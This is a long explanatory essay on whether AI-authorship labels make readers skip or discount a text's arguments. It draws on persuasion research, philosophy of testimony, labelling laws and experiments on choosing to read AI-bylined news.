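# Does Labelling a Text as AI-Made Lead Readers to Skip Its Arguments?

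## What an AI label is and what it could do to a reader

An AI label is any statement to a reader that an AI system wrote all or part of a text, or edited it. It may be true or false, and it may come from a publisher, a social media platform, the author or a commenter. Some readers who see a label read the text as they would have without it. Others trust the text less or read it less closely, and some refuse to read it.

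The refusal has a shorthand, "AI;DR" ("AI; didn't read"), after the older "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Leon Furze's *AI;DR* (2026) describes an early case. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a long public letter. David Minnigerode, a developer, replied on Threads that the letter was "definitely tl;dr. But also kinda ai;dr", and winced at some of its sentences. The reply did not address Sharma's reasons for resigning. Nobody had labelled the letter as AI-made, and Minnigerode guessed from the style that AI was involved, but the reply served as a label for anyone who saw it before the letter. Minnigerode had read enough of the letter to dislike the prose, so "didn't read" is not always literal.

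A Mastodon user had proposed the expression as a joke about eighteen months earlier, in September 2024. Garson O'Toole (2026), in *Initialism*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recorded a Bluesky user's call on 11 February 2026 for everyone to adopt it, and by March it was among Macquarie Dictionary's *Words to Watch March 2026* (2026). Accounts of its meaning differ slightly. Furze treats TL;DR as a complaint about the time a text takes to read and AI;DR as a complaint about where the text came from, since a reader has no obligation to read what nobody took the trouble to write. The Macquarie Dictionary editors explain that someone who uses AI;DR may also see reading AI text as a poor use of time. A friend's recommendation might persuade a reader who expects to waste time, but it would give a reader who objects to the text's origin no reason to relent.

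### Five stages of reading

A reader goes through five stages between noticing a text and acting on it. A label could affect one stage without affecting the next.

| Stage | What a label could change | What a researcher could record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether the reader starts at all | Clicks, choices between texts |
| Attending | How much of the text the reader takes in | Reading time, eye movements, recall |
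| Weighing | Whether good arguments count for more than bad ones | The gap in persuasion between a strong and a weak version |
| Changing one's mind | How far the reader's belief moves | Opinions after reading, ratings of credibility |
| Passing it on | Whether the reader shares or recommends the text | Shares, stated intentions to share |

Skipping means declining to read a text, or to consider its arguments, because of who or what wrote it. A person can skip at any of the first three stages, by not clicking, by skimming, or by reading every word but ignoring the reasoning when judging the text. Discounting happens at the fourth stage, when someone has read the text but gives it less credence because of its author. Neither fully determines whether people share a text, since they pass on articles they have not opened and don't always share articles that convinced them.

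Skipping at the weighing stage and discounting can both leave the reader less persuaded, but they differ in the argument-quality effect, which is the gap between how far strong and weak arguments move readers. In an invented example, a strong argument without a label moves readers 10 points along an opinion scale and a weak one moves them 2, an average of 6. If the label changes those figures to 7 and −1, the average drops to 3 but the gap is still 8 points, so readers are weighing the argument and marking everything down by the same amount. If both arguments instead move readers 3 points when labelled, the average is again 3, but the gap is gone and the quality of the reasoning no longer makes a difference. A study that reports only average persuasion therefore cannot distinguish skipping from discounting.

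### Why a label might replace the argument

People who judge a claim quickly by its author instead of its content are using what psychologists call a source heuristic. This saves effort, since nobody has time to check everything, and is often accurate enough.

In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain when people rely on such shortcuts. In the model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message follow a "central" route and respond to its arguments, while others follow a "peripheral" route and respond to cues such as the author's standing. Shelly Chaiken made a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing, and said people could use both at once. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students about a plan for compulsory final examinations. Students who expected the plan to affect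 them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the report proposing it came from an expert commission or a high school class.

Under the theory, an AI label could either reduce or increase how much readers weigh a text's arguments. Someone scrolling through a feed may use the label as a reason to stop thinking, while someone with a stake in the subject may take it as a warning and check the reasoning more carefully than usual.

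Algorithm aversion is a narrower idea. It means preferring human work or advice to a machine's even when the machine's is as good. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had done better. The condition "as good" is essential because a reader who avoids AI text after finding most of the AI text in their feed poor may be right about the feed.

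Anti-intellectualism is a generalised distrust of experts and intellectuals, not a lack of schooling. People who dismiss AI text are accused of it because they seem to do something similar, rejecting reasoning without examining it. TALK2CLAUDE's newsletter essay *Argumentum ad machinam* (2026) treats this as a new form of the genetic fallacy, the old error of judging an idea by where it came from. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* makes a milder complaint, that people who call all AI output "slop", a pejorative for low-effort AI content, will miss the small part worth keeping.

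The comparison with anti-intellectualism is loose, though. TALK2CLAUDE lists several motives for dismissal: honest caution about systems that invent references, snobbery towards people who cannot afford human assistants, a belief that only thoughts from a human brain deserve a hearing, and the lack of a counter-argument. None of these requires distrust of experts, and someone may write "AI;DR" out of respect for human scholarship. TALK2CLAUDE also concedes that AI has reduced the effort of producing text but not of reading it.

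### Separating the label from the writing

AI prose often has a recognisable manner, and readers may dislike the manner whatever the label. To see the problem, write R(text, label) for the average response of a group of readers. A study that compares honestly labelled AI text with honestly labelled human text measures

R(AI text, AI label) − R(human text, human label).

That difference is the sum of two others:

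[R(AI text, AI label) − R(AI text, human label)] + [R(AI text, human label) − R(human text, human label)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the label, and the second is the effect of changing only the words. A poor result for AI in the honest comparison could come from either effect, or from a large effect in one partly offset by an opposite effect in the other.

An identical-text design measures the first bracket directly. Everyone reads the same words, and the researchers randomly assign what each person hears about the author, so the groups differ on average only in the label. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an example. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write policy arguments on geoengineering, drug importation, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms, and edited them only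 to correct factual errors. More than 1,500 Americans each read one of the arguments. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. They then asked separately how much participants supported the policy, how confident they were in that support, how accurate they thought the message was and how willing they were to share it.

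The label changed who people thought the author was, but did not significantly change their support, their judgment of accuracy or their willingness to share. Because perceived authorship changed, the lack of significant differences can't be explained by nobody noticing the label. Two features of the set-up limit how far the result generalizes. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, unlike "AI;DR". Participants were also shown the argument, so the experiment could not detect anyone who would have declined to open it.

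That second limit applies to any study that assigns people their reading, and it can hide a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people see a link, 200 open it, and half of those who open it change their minds. Now suppose a label cuts the number who open it to 100 but has no effect on anyone who reads on. A laboratory experiment with assigned reading would show no effect, even though outside the laboratory the label would reduce the number of people who change their minds from 100 to 50. Researchers can measure this effect while keeping the text identical by putting different labels on the same headline or summary and recording who chooses to continue.

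### Who attaches the label

A label required by a law or platform has standard wording and goes on every text in some category. Readers can learn the text's category from it, but not how careful or candid the author was.

An author's own disclosure can give more detail. "I dictated this and had a model tidy the grammar" and "a model wrote this from my outline" are both AI labels by the definition above, but they describe very different work. A disclosure is also evidence about the author, who volunteered something that might count against the text. If readers then respond differently, they may be reacting to the author's admission as much as to the use of AI.

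When another reader accuses a text of being AI-made, the accusation is a guess that can be wrong, and it is usually contemptuous. Furze recounts experiments at Cornell and Stanford in which participants trusted Airbnb host profiles less when they suspected a machine had written them, although people had written every profile. The Algorithmic Bridge's *It's AI, so I Didn't Read* argues that people who are good at spotting AI text tend to be good at producing it, so the people keenest to say "AI;DR" are the worst placed to apply it. An experiment with a neutral "written by AI" label may show little about how a sneering reply affects the next reader.

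A watermark becomes a label only when someone displays it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key to settle low-stakes choices between words, such as "overcast" or "grey". Readers cannot see the resulting pattern, but someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in producing the text. The estimate is weaker for short passages and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. In *The Watermarking Era*, Risto Uuk (2026) reports the view of Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that AI companies will need to work with platforms to make such marks visible. Pasquarelli also points to evidence that engagement falls once people know that media is AI-generated, though "engagement" can cover clicks, reading time and shares, which occur at different stages of a reader's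 response.

### Labelling rules now in force

China has had labelling rules for text since 1 September 2025. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require the AI services they cover to put a visible notice at the beginning, middle or end of generated text, or beside it. A user may ask for a copy without the notice, but must declare the content as AI-generated when publishing it. Platforms must check files for hidden marks and add a visible notice when they find one. If a platform finds no mark and the user has declared nothing, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must tell readers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

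In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Luiza Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A separate duty requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to put a visible label on AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines for breaking either duty run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

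The visible-label duty is narrower than it sounds. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the Act, the duty does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, most advertising copy, or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label. Purely personal use is also outside the Act, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty therefore does not cover most of the forum posts and comments that attract an "AI;DR", so readers there depend on platforms' own rules, authors' disclosures and each other's suspicions.

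Text that law enforcement bodies have legal authority to generate is exempt. A much broader exception covers text that has had human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission sets fact-checking as the minimum for this review, so a spelling check or a cursory sign-off is not enough. The exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. For example, an unreviewed AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council needs a label until the responsible editor reviews it.

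Two federal labelling bills introduced in the United States in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* reports that New York's legislature has approved a bill on substantially AI-generated news and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, but the legislature's approval alone does not make it law.

A label's position determines which stages it can affect. The Commission gives the start of the text as an example of where to put a label, so someone who clicks on a headline may see it only after opening the article. A Chinese notice at the end of a text may come too late to affect anything except whether the reader believes the text and shares it.

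The European exception also changes what a label means. A newspaper may print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it, so a reader cannot assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article. If a publisher labels only when the law requires it, the reader learns from a label that a machine produced or altered the text and that the text did not meet the Act's conditions for human checking and responsibility. A reader who trusts such a text less may be reacting to the lack of an editor's check.

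## When it is reasonable to stop at the label

A reader who learns that no editor checked a text has some reason to be wary of it. That may be enough reason not to read the text, but it is seldom enough to reject its conclusions. TALK2CLAUDE's complaint about "AI;DR" does not distinguish between these responses. It covers anyone who dismisses an argument without examining it, although declining to read an argument is much easier to defend than calling it wrong.

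### Where a text came from and whether it is right

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a claim is false or an argument bad from its origin alone. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains it using a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the "context of discovery", such as how a physicist came upon a theorem, and the "context of justification", the reasoning that supports the theorem. Someone commits the fallacy by treating a fact about discovery as though it settled justification. Ward discusses Sigmund Freud, who traced the belief in reward and punishment after death to the helplessness of childhood and concluded that nobody was justified in holding it. The belief might be true even if Freud was right about its source. "A machine wrote this, so it is wrong" has the same flaw, because what a machine writes might also be true.

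Origins do sometimes matter, though. In an example that Ward takes from Larry Wright, a clunking noise causes a driver to believe that the car needs servicing, and the noise is also good evidence that it does. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* counts criticism of a claim's origin as a fallacy only when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. With AI text, the relevance can change from one sentence to the next. "I nursed my father through this illness" is worthless as a report if a model made it up. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is equally good whoever wrote it. "Rents in the city fell by 4% last year" is somewhere in between, because the label doesn't show whether anyone looked up the figure.

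If most AI text is wrong, it is reasonable to infer that a particular AI text is probably wrong too, but people usually have too little evidence that most of it is wrong. A reader who has found 95% of labelled texts useless may have learned only that they are padded, obvious or off the point, and obvious texts consist mostly of true statements.

### When the author stops mattering

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses probability to explain why an author's standing should matter less once a reader has the argument. In his example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and judges it 90% likely to be true. He gives an equally surprising claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, only 10%. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur confirms that the references check out. Barry now has "at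 best a minor advantage", because his opinion was useful as a sign that good arguments existed, and Arthur now has the arguments.

Yudkowsky compares this to a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and hearing that it is also night changes nothing. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day. If the truth of a claim gives rise to arguments, and the arguments give rise to expert belief, then in the same way

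P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument).

Put "a machine wrote it" in the place of expert belief, and the label should drop out too.

The equation holds only if Arthur understands the technical case, which is otherwise just "impressive noises", and if the case is complete. The economist Robin Hanson replied beneath the essay that it rarely is, because people often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes entirely irrelevant. A good authority is more likely to know about counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and hearing the argument doesn't remove that advantage.

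Even where the conditions hold, the principle is about how to judge an argument after reading it, so it gives Arthur no reason to read Charles's technical case. It is a reason against discounting a text that one has read and understood, and against reading every word while ignoring the reasoning, but not against leaving a text unopened.

### Arguments a reader cannot check

Another example in Yudkowsky's essay helps show when screening off fails. One die normally gives no information about another, but if someone knows that two dice add up to 7, learning that the first shows 6 tells them that the second shows 1. How convincing a text seems is a bit like that sum, because it depends partly on whether the conclusion is true and partly on the author's skill at sounding right. A reader who cannot check the reasoning sees only how convincing the text seems, so knowing something about the author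 helps them judge how much of that is due to the conclusion being true.

In terms of odds,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing case | true, author) ÷ P(convincing case | false, author).

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then reads a convincing case for it. To use invented figures, a careful specialist might produce a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the specialist wrote this one, the reader's odds should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A glib author who will argue for anything might produce a convincing case 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reader should stay at 50%.

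Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), from the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a case where the ratio is 1. Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it obviously correct. He thought the same of the rebuttals, and then of the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, several of them nearly as persuasive, whose theories contradicted one another. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right, so he concluded that his sense of conviction was not evidence in ancient history. He now accepts what the professors think and would prefer not to hear even a good argument for a radically different Early Bronze Age.

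On this defence of skipping, even a reader with plenty of time might do well to skip a text, because reading it could mislead them but not inform them. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any position on request, so a non-specialist has some reason to treat its arguments as Alexander treats Velikovsky's. But people write misleading arguments too, as Velikovsky did, so a reader who skips only labelled texts is still exposed to human cranks. Whether to skip depends on the subject and on what the reader knows. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most matters and reserves his refusal for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to refuse, since only they can find out that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

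The readers who most need this caution may not realise that it applies to them. In 2024 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that popular cranks win debates partly because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. Such an audience would think it had met Yudkowsky's conditions and would feel justified in ignoring the author's poor standing.

The odds formula also shows that a reader with good reason to skip an argument doesn't necessarily have reason to doubt its conclusion. The glib author leaves the reader at 50%, where they started. The figure would fall below that only if the author made convincing cases more often for false claims than for true ones, as a paid propagandist might, or a person who turned to AI only when their own case was weak. Without evidence of something like that, a reader who says "AI;DR" should keep whatever opinion of the conclusion they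 already had.

### Facts that a reader has to take on trust

Some readers can follow an argument's logic but can't check its facts. Suppose a valid argument needs ten factual statements to be true. If its author gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. If the author is right 90% of the time, it is about 35%. The wording and logic could be identical in both cases, so the source still matters even after the most careful reading. This applies to an account of what happened at a meeting, for example, though not to a proof that a computer has checked.

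TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a general case for stopping at the label. Most of what people tell each other is hard to verify, so listeners rely on speakers to stake some of their reputation on it, answer questions and correct mistakes. Listeners also keep track of who has been right about what. TsviBT argues that nobody takes this responsibility for text that comes straight from a model. A text that a person thought through can therefore call for a different response from an identical text that nobody did.

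TsviBT also argues that people shouldn't post such text if it contains surprising claims they haven't investigated. If they have investigated the claims, TsviBT thinks they could write something better themselves, and if nothing in the text is surprising, there is little point in posting it.

The step about people who have investigated is the weak one. Plenty of people can research a question well and still write about it badly, or slowly, or in a language they learned late. They can also stake their reputation on a text without typing every sentence. TALK2CLAUDE proposes asking who takes responsibility for the argument, meaning who is prepared to defend, revise or retract it. Someone who publishes a model's draft under their own name, vouches for the facts and answers questions has provided much of what TsviBT wants, while an anonymous account that posts raw output has provided none of it.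 The European exemption for text under editorial responsibility follows similar reasoning. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes the text, but a reader who sees only the word "AI" can't tell how much a person changed.

### What effort used to show

Readers could once learn something about an author from good prose because it took work to write. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling theory, a signal is credible when it is hard to send, especially if it is harder for people who lack the quality it signals. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied one such signal on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and an asking price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on a site where bids ran from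 $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job. After models spread, employers valued tailoring much less and it no longer predicted success. In a simulation of the earlier market without this signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined about five million cover letters from the same site, written before and after it launched its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the drop also affected letters from people who had not used it. Hidden AI use thus made honest effort less valuable too, which gives people who write unaided a reason to want reliable labels. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation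 scores instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

Many readers still judge writers by how polished their text is. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI thought the AI-assisted writers were more competent and came from more privileged groups. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) likewise reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. With a label, such readers at least know that the fluency may not be the author's.

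Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that readers don't owe their attention to text that nobody made the effort to write. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop*, Hanna repeats a line from their book *The AI Con*: if the writers couldn't be bothered to write something, "why should we be bothered to read it?" She treats effort as a sign that someone cares about the audience. She also resents the mental work of deciding whether something is slop, and an honest label would spare her some of that work.

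This is hard to fault as a point about what readers owe to writers, although nobody owes a stranger's essay an hour even if the stranger worked hard on it. It is a less reliable guide to what is worth reading. People consult train timetables without asking how much effort went into the wording. Authors can also put in effort after the model has finished. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted most AI-generated cover letters with little or no change. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. The extra time may not have caused the offers, since people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024) would require a human to improve AI text before posting it, unless the author is presenting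 it as a sample of AI writing.

### Working out whether to read

Whether a text is worth reading depends on the effort it takes and the chance that it is useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a useful text is worth 10 units to a reader, a useless one is worth nothing, and the effort of reading either takes away 1 unit. Suppose also that 20% of unlabelled texts are useful but only 5% of labelled ones. Reading an unlabelled text then gains the reader 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit on average, while reading a labelled one gains 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, a loss. If the only choices are to read or to skip, the reader should skip every labelled text.

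Most readers can also skim. Suppose skimming a text takes 0.1 units of effort, reading it takes 1, and the reader goes on to read 90% of the useful texts and 20% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 labelled texts, the reader would then read 45 of the 50 useful ones and 190 of the 950 useless ones. This yields 450 in value, measured in the same units, for 100 units of effort on skimming and 235 on reading. The net gain is 115, or 0.115 per text, which is better than reading everything or skipping everything.

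If p is the share of useful texts, reading everything gains 10p − 1 per text and skimming first gains 8.3p − 0.3.

| Share of texts that are useful | Read everything | Skim first | Skip everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.80 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.50 | 0.115 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0 |

Skipping everything is best only when fewer than about 3.6% of texts are useful. Above about 41%, the reader should just read without skimming. Between those thresholds, skimming is best, and both the labelled and unlabelled texts fall in that range. With these figures, the label shouldn't change what the reader does, although it does change how much they can expect to gain.

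As AI text improves in substance, p rises and the case for skipping it weakens. If labelled texts reached 20%, the label would no longer help a reader choose. Above that, the same arithmetic would give readers more reason to be wary of unlabelled texts. Models have improved quickly, so a reader who settled on a figure two years ago and has avoided AI text since is probably using a figure that is too low, and has no way of finding out.

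Improvement in style alone has the opposite effect, because more useless texts pass a skim. When 5% of texts are useful, the gain from skimming is 0.305 − 0.95f, where f is the share of useless texts that pass. The gain falls from 0.115 when f is 20% to zero at about 32%. At 40% it is a loss of 0.075, and skipping everything is the best policy. The difficulty of spotting useless AI texts is therefore a better reason for skipping than bad writing is.

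So far, the model has assumed that the reader can take on every text worth the time it takes. Someone with a fixed amount of time has to compare texts with each other. If they skim first, they get about 4.1 in value per unit of time from unlabelled texts and about 1.3 from labelled ones. If there are more unlabelled texts than they can get through, they should skip the labelled ones entirely, even though skimming those would be worthwhile on its own. Few people run out of things to read, so this is probably the strongest practical argument for "AI;DR".

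Higher stakes can make it worth reading past the label. If a useful text were worth 100 instead of 10, reading every labelled text in full would gain 4 on average, even if only 5% of them were useful. A recommendation from someone who has read a text also gives a better estimate of its value than its category does. These calculations count only the reader's own gain, so everyone can have a sound personal reason to leave a labelled text for someone else to read, even if it contains an argument that would matter to many people.

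### Whether skipping wrongs the writer

A policy that saves readers time can still be unfair to writers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credibility. In her main example, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man who is telling the truth, despite evidence that clears him. The jurors wrong him as a knower as well as sending him to prison.

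Giving a speaker too little credibility isn't by itself a testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who mistakes another ethicist for a medic because a website lists him under medical sciences, and so gives his opinion on an ethical question too little weight. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and would not count it as testimonial injustice even if the web search had been hopelessly careless. A hearer's duty is to match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. By that standard, a reader who trusts AI-assisted text less because of its track record does nothing wrong, though one who underrates a careful author because the text was labelled only "AI" makes the same mistake as the ethicist.

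In another of Fricker's examples, which is closer to AI-assisted writing, the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method and so give too little credibility to authors who use it. Fricker counts this as a real testimonial injustice, but an "incidental" one, because the prejudice does not follow the authors into other parts of their lives, though it may still wreck their careers. Writing with AI is also a method, so readers do the same incidental injustice to people who use it if they would mark down AI-assisted work regardless of its track record.

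The charge that stopping at the label is unjust to the author assumes the author knows something that readers are refusing to credit. Vučković (2025), in *In Defence of LLM-Based Tools in Scientific Writing*, takes up Varun Grover's distinction between innovation goals, which concern the content of research, and communication goals, which concern its presentation. A biologist who ran the experiments and had a model repair the English has knowledge to pass on. But if someone asks a model for an essay on crop rotation and posts it without checking, readers who skip it aren't dismissing any knowledge of that person's. Whether to credit the machine itself is a separate issue. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies Fricker's analysis to AI systems' reports about their own inner states, but any injustice there would be to the AI system, not its user.

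Suspicion of AI use raises a more serious problem than honest labels do, because it falls more heavily on some groups. Vučković cites research in which detection software wrongly flagged many English essays by Chinese students and almost none by American students, apparently because the Chinese students' wording was more predictable. People who write in a second language may therefore lose credibility because they are wrongly suspected of using AI. If the same prejudice about their English also holds them back at work or in education, the injustice is what Fricker calls "systematic", the kind that Tom Robinson suffered. Skipping the text can make the injustice worse than discounting it would, because a reader who never opens the text can't notice that the suspicion was wrong.

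Ordinary readers don't wrong a stranger by choosing to read something else. But people such as journal referees, examiners and officials who hear appeals have taken on a duty to read, so the time and effort of reading is a poor excuse for them. They may enforce a rule against AI use if the author knew about it. Otherwise, the label is a reason to check the facts more carefully. Anyone who tells others that a text's conclusion is wrong has a milder duty. They needn't have read the text, but they need a reason that would still count if a person had written the text, unless the conclusion depends on facts for which the author's word is the only evidence.

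## Experiments on whether people choose to read labelled text

Experiments that assign people a text cannot show whether they would have opened it, so a few researchers have asked people what they would choose to read. When Americans choose between headlines, an AI byline makes them less likely to pick a story. People who have already read part of a text seem at least as willing to continue when they believe AI wrote it.

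### Choosing between headlines

The fullest evidence comes from *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025). It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between items whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. In September 2024, 2,011 Americans looked at five pairs of mock Facebook posts, each with a news headline and a photo. The researchers had told them that any item might come from a person or from AI, and that "AI News", actually a fictitious outlet, published articles made without human intervention.

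The posts varied in five ways. The outlet was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or AI News. The byline named a human journalist, read "Article generated by AI", or was missing. The headline favoured Republicans, Democrats or neither, and its topic was abortion, immigration, veterans or infrastructure. The post also showed high, medium or low numbers of likes, comments and shares. The same headlines appeared with human and AI bylines, as in other experiments that kept the text identical. Half of the respondents said which article in each pair was more trustworthy, and the other half said which they would choose to read in more detail, so the reading results come from about 1,000 people and 5,000 choices.

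People were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose to read a post when it had a human byline than when it had an AI byline. They also chose posts with no byline more often than posts with an AI byline. Showing a medium number of likes, comments and shares instead of a low number raised the chance that people chose a post by only about 2 points.

The choice of outlet also mattered. Here, a "like-minded" outlet is Fox News for Republicans and MSNBC for Democrats, and an "opposing" outlet is the reverse.

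| Outlet on the post | How often people chose it to read | How often people chose it as more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 58% | 64% |
| AI News | 45% | 41% |
| Opposing | 42% | 40% |

Zoizner and colleagues expected AI News to do better than opposing outlets, because people often think of machines as neutral. AI News led by 3 points among readers, a gap small enough to be due to chance, and there was practically no difference in trust. The results were similar for divisive and calmer topics, and even respondents who generally trusted AI rated AI News no better than the other side's outlet.

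In one follow-up analysis, when a post said that AI had written the article, respondents still found it more trustworthy if it came from an outlet on their own side, but they were no more willing to read it. A Democrat, for example, might trust an AI-written MSNBC story more than other AI-written stories but be no keener to open it. That would be a reason to measure whether readers skip a text separately from whether they discount it, but the evidence is thin. Different people answered the questions about trust and reading, and the analysis split the data into smaller groups, so it could have missed a modest preference for reading articles from respondents' own side.

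### How much a ten-point gap tells us

The 10-point figure is what researchers call an average marginal component effect. For the byline, it is the average of

P(chosen | human byline, other features) − P(chosen | AI byline, other features)

over the other features of the post and over the posts that it competes with. Some of those competitors have the same kind of byline. If the effects of the features simply add up, a 10-point effect means that a human-bylined post would beat an otherwise comparable AI-bylined post about 60% of the time.

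Very different groups of readers could produce that 60%. Everyone might lean slightly towards human authors, or a fifth of people might always choose the human byline while the rest ignore bylines, which also gives 60% (20% + ½ × 80%). A newspaper that printed AI bylines might lose hardly any readers in the first case but a fifth of them in the second. We can't tell from the average effect alone which case is closer to the truth.

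Respondents had to pick one post from each pair, so the average post had a 50% chance of being chosen. The 45% for AI News therefore means that its posts did somewhat worse than average, not that 45% of people would open an AI News story. The 13-point gap between AI News and like-minded outlets overstates the effect of the outlet's name, because AI News posts never carried a human byline and partisan outlets never ran headlines in favour of the other party. After Zoizner and colleagues adjusted for the posts' other features, the gap was 8 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 11).

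A forced choice shows which item people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who finds the human article slightly more appealing will pick the human byline, and so will someone who would never open an AI article. If both posts in a pair carry AI bylines, the person who avoids AI articles still has to pick one, and the researchers record a choice to read it. On a real feed that person could scroll past both, as Zoizner and colleagues acknowledge.

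The set-up may have exaggerated the byline's effect in other ways. The introduction drew attention to AI authorship before respondents saw any posts, whereas people scrolling through a feed may not notice who wrote each post. Respondents also had to compare many features across five successive pairs, which may have encouraged them to rely on simple cues. The choice was also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to spend time on the article they chose.

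Still, readers with more articles than time could leave most labelled articles unopened even if they only mildly dislike AI bylines. The 10-point effect is therefore good evidence that an AI label makes people less likely to choose a text when they have others to read, but it is not good evidence that many people have a rule against reading AI text.

### Deciding whether to carry on

In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2025), Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues revealed who wrote the text only after people had read some of it. In May 2024 they gave 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland two excerpts each from articles on Swiss politics. One group read articles by journalists at SRF, the public broadcaster. A second read versions that ChatGPT rewrote from the full originals, and a third read articles that ChatGPT produced from only the headline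 and opening summary. Each excerpt stopped at 150 words, as if at a paywall.

Before learning about the authorship, the three groups gave the excerpts almost the same scores for credibility, readability and expertise. Average credibility, for example, ranged from 3.37 to 3.39 out of 5. The researchers then told everyone how the texts had been produced and asked whether they would continue reading. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 2.48 for the journalists' articles, 3.08 for the rewritten ones and 3.18 for those generated by ChatGPT. The researchers had expected AI involvement to make people less willing to continue.

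People who had just read two AI articles rated them as highly as other participants rated the journalists' articles, and said they were fairly willing to finish them. But they were no more willing than the other groups to read AI-generated news in future. The averages for the three groups were 2.37, 2.34 and 2.46, with no significant difference between them.

The order in which participants saw the text and the label may explain much of the contrast with the American experiment. Someone looking at a headline has little evidence of an article's quality, so the byline can matter a lot. After 150 words, a reader has an impression of the writing and knows whether the subject is interesting, so the label matters less. When asked about future reading, the Swiss participants had to judge articles they had not seen, as the Americans had, and they were still reluctant to read those labelled as AI-made.

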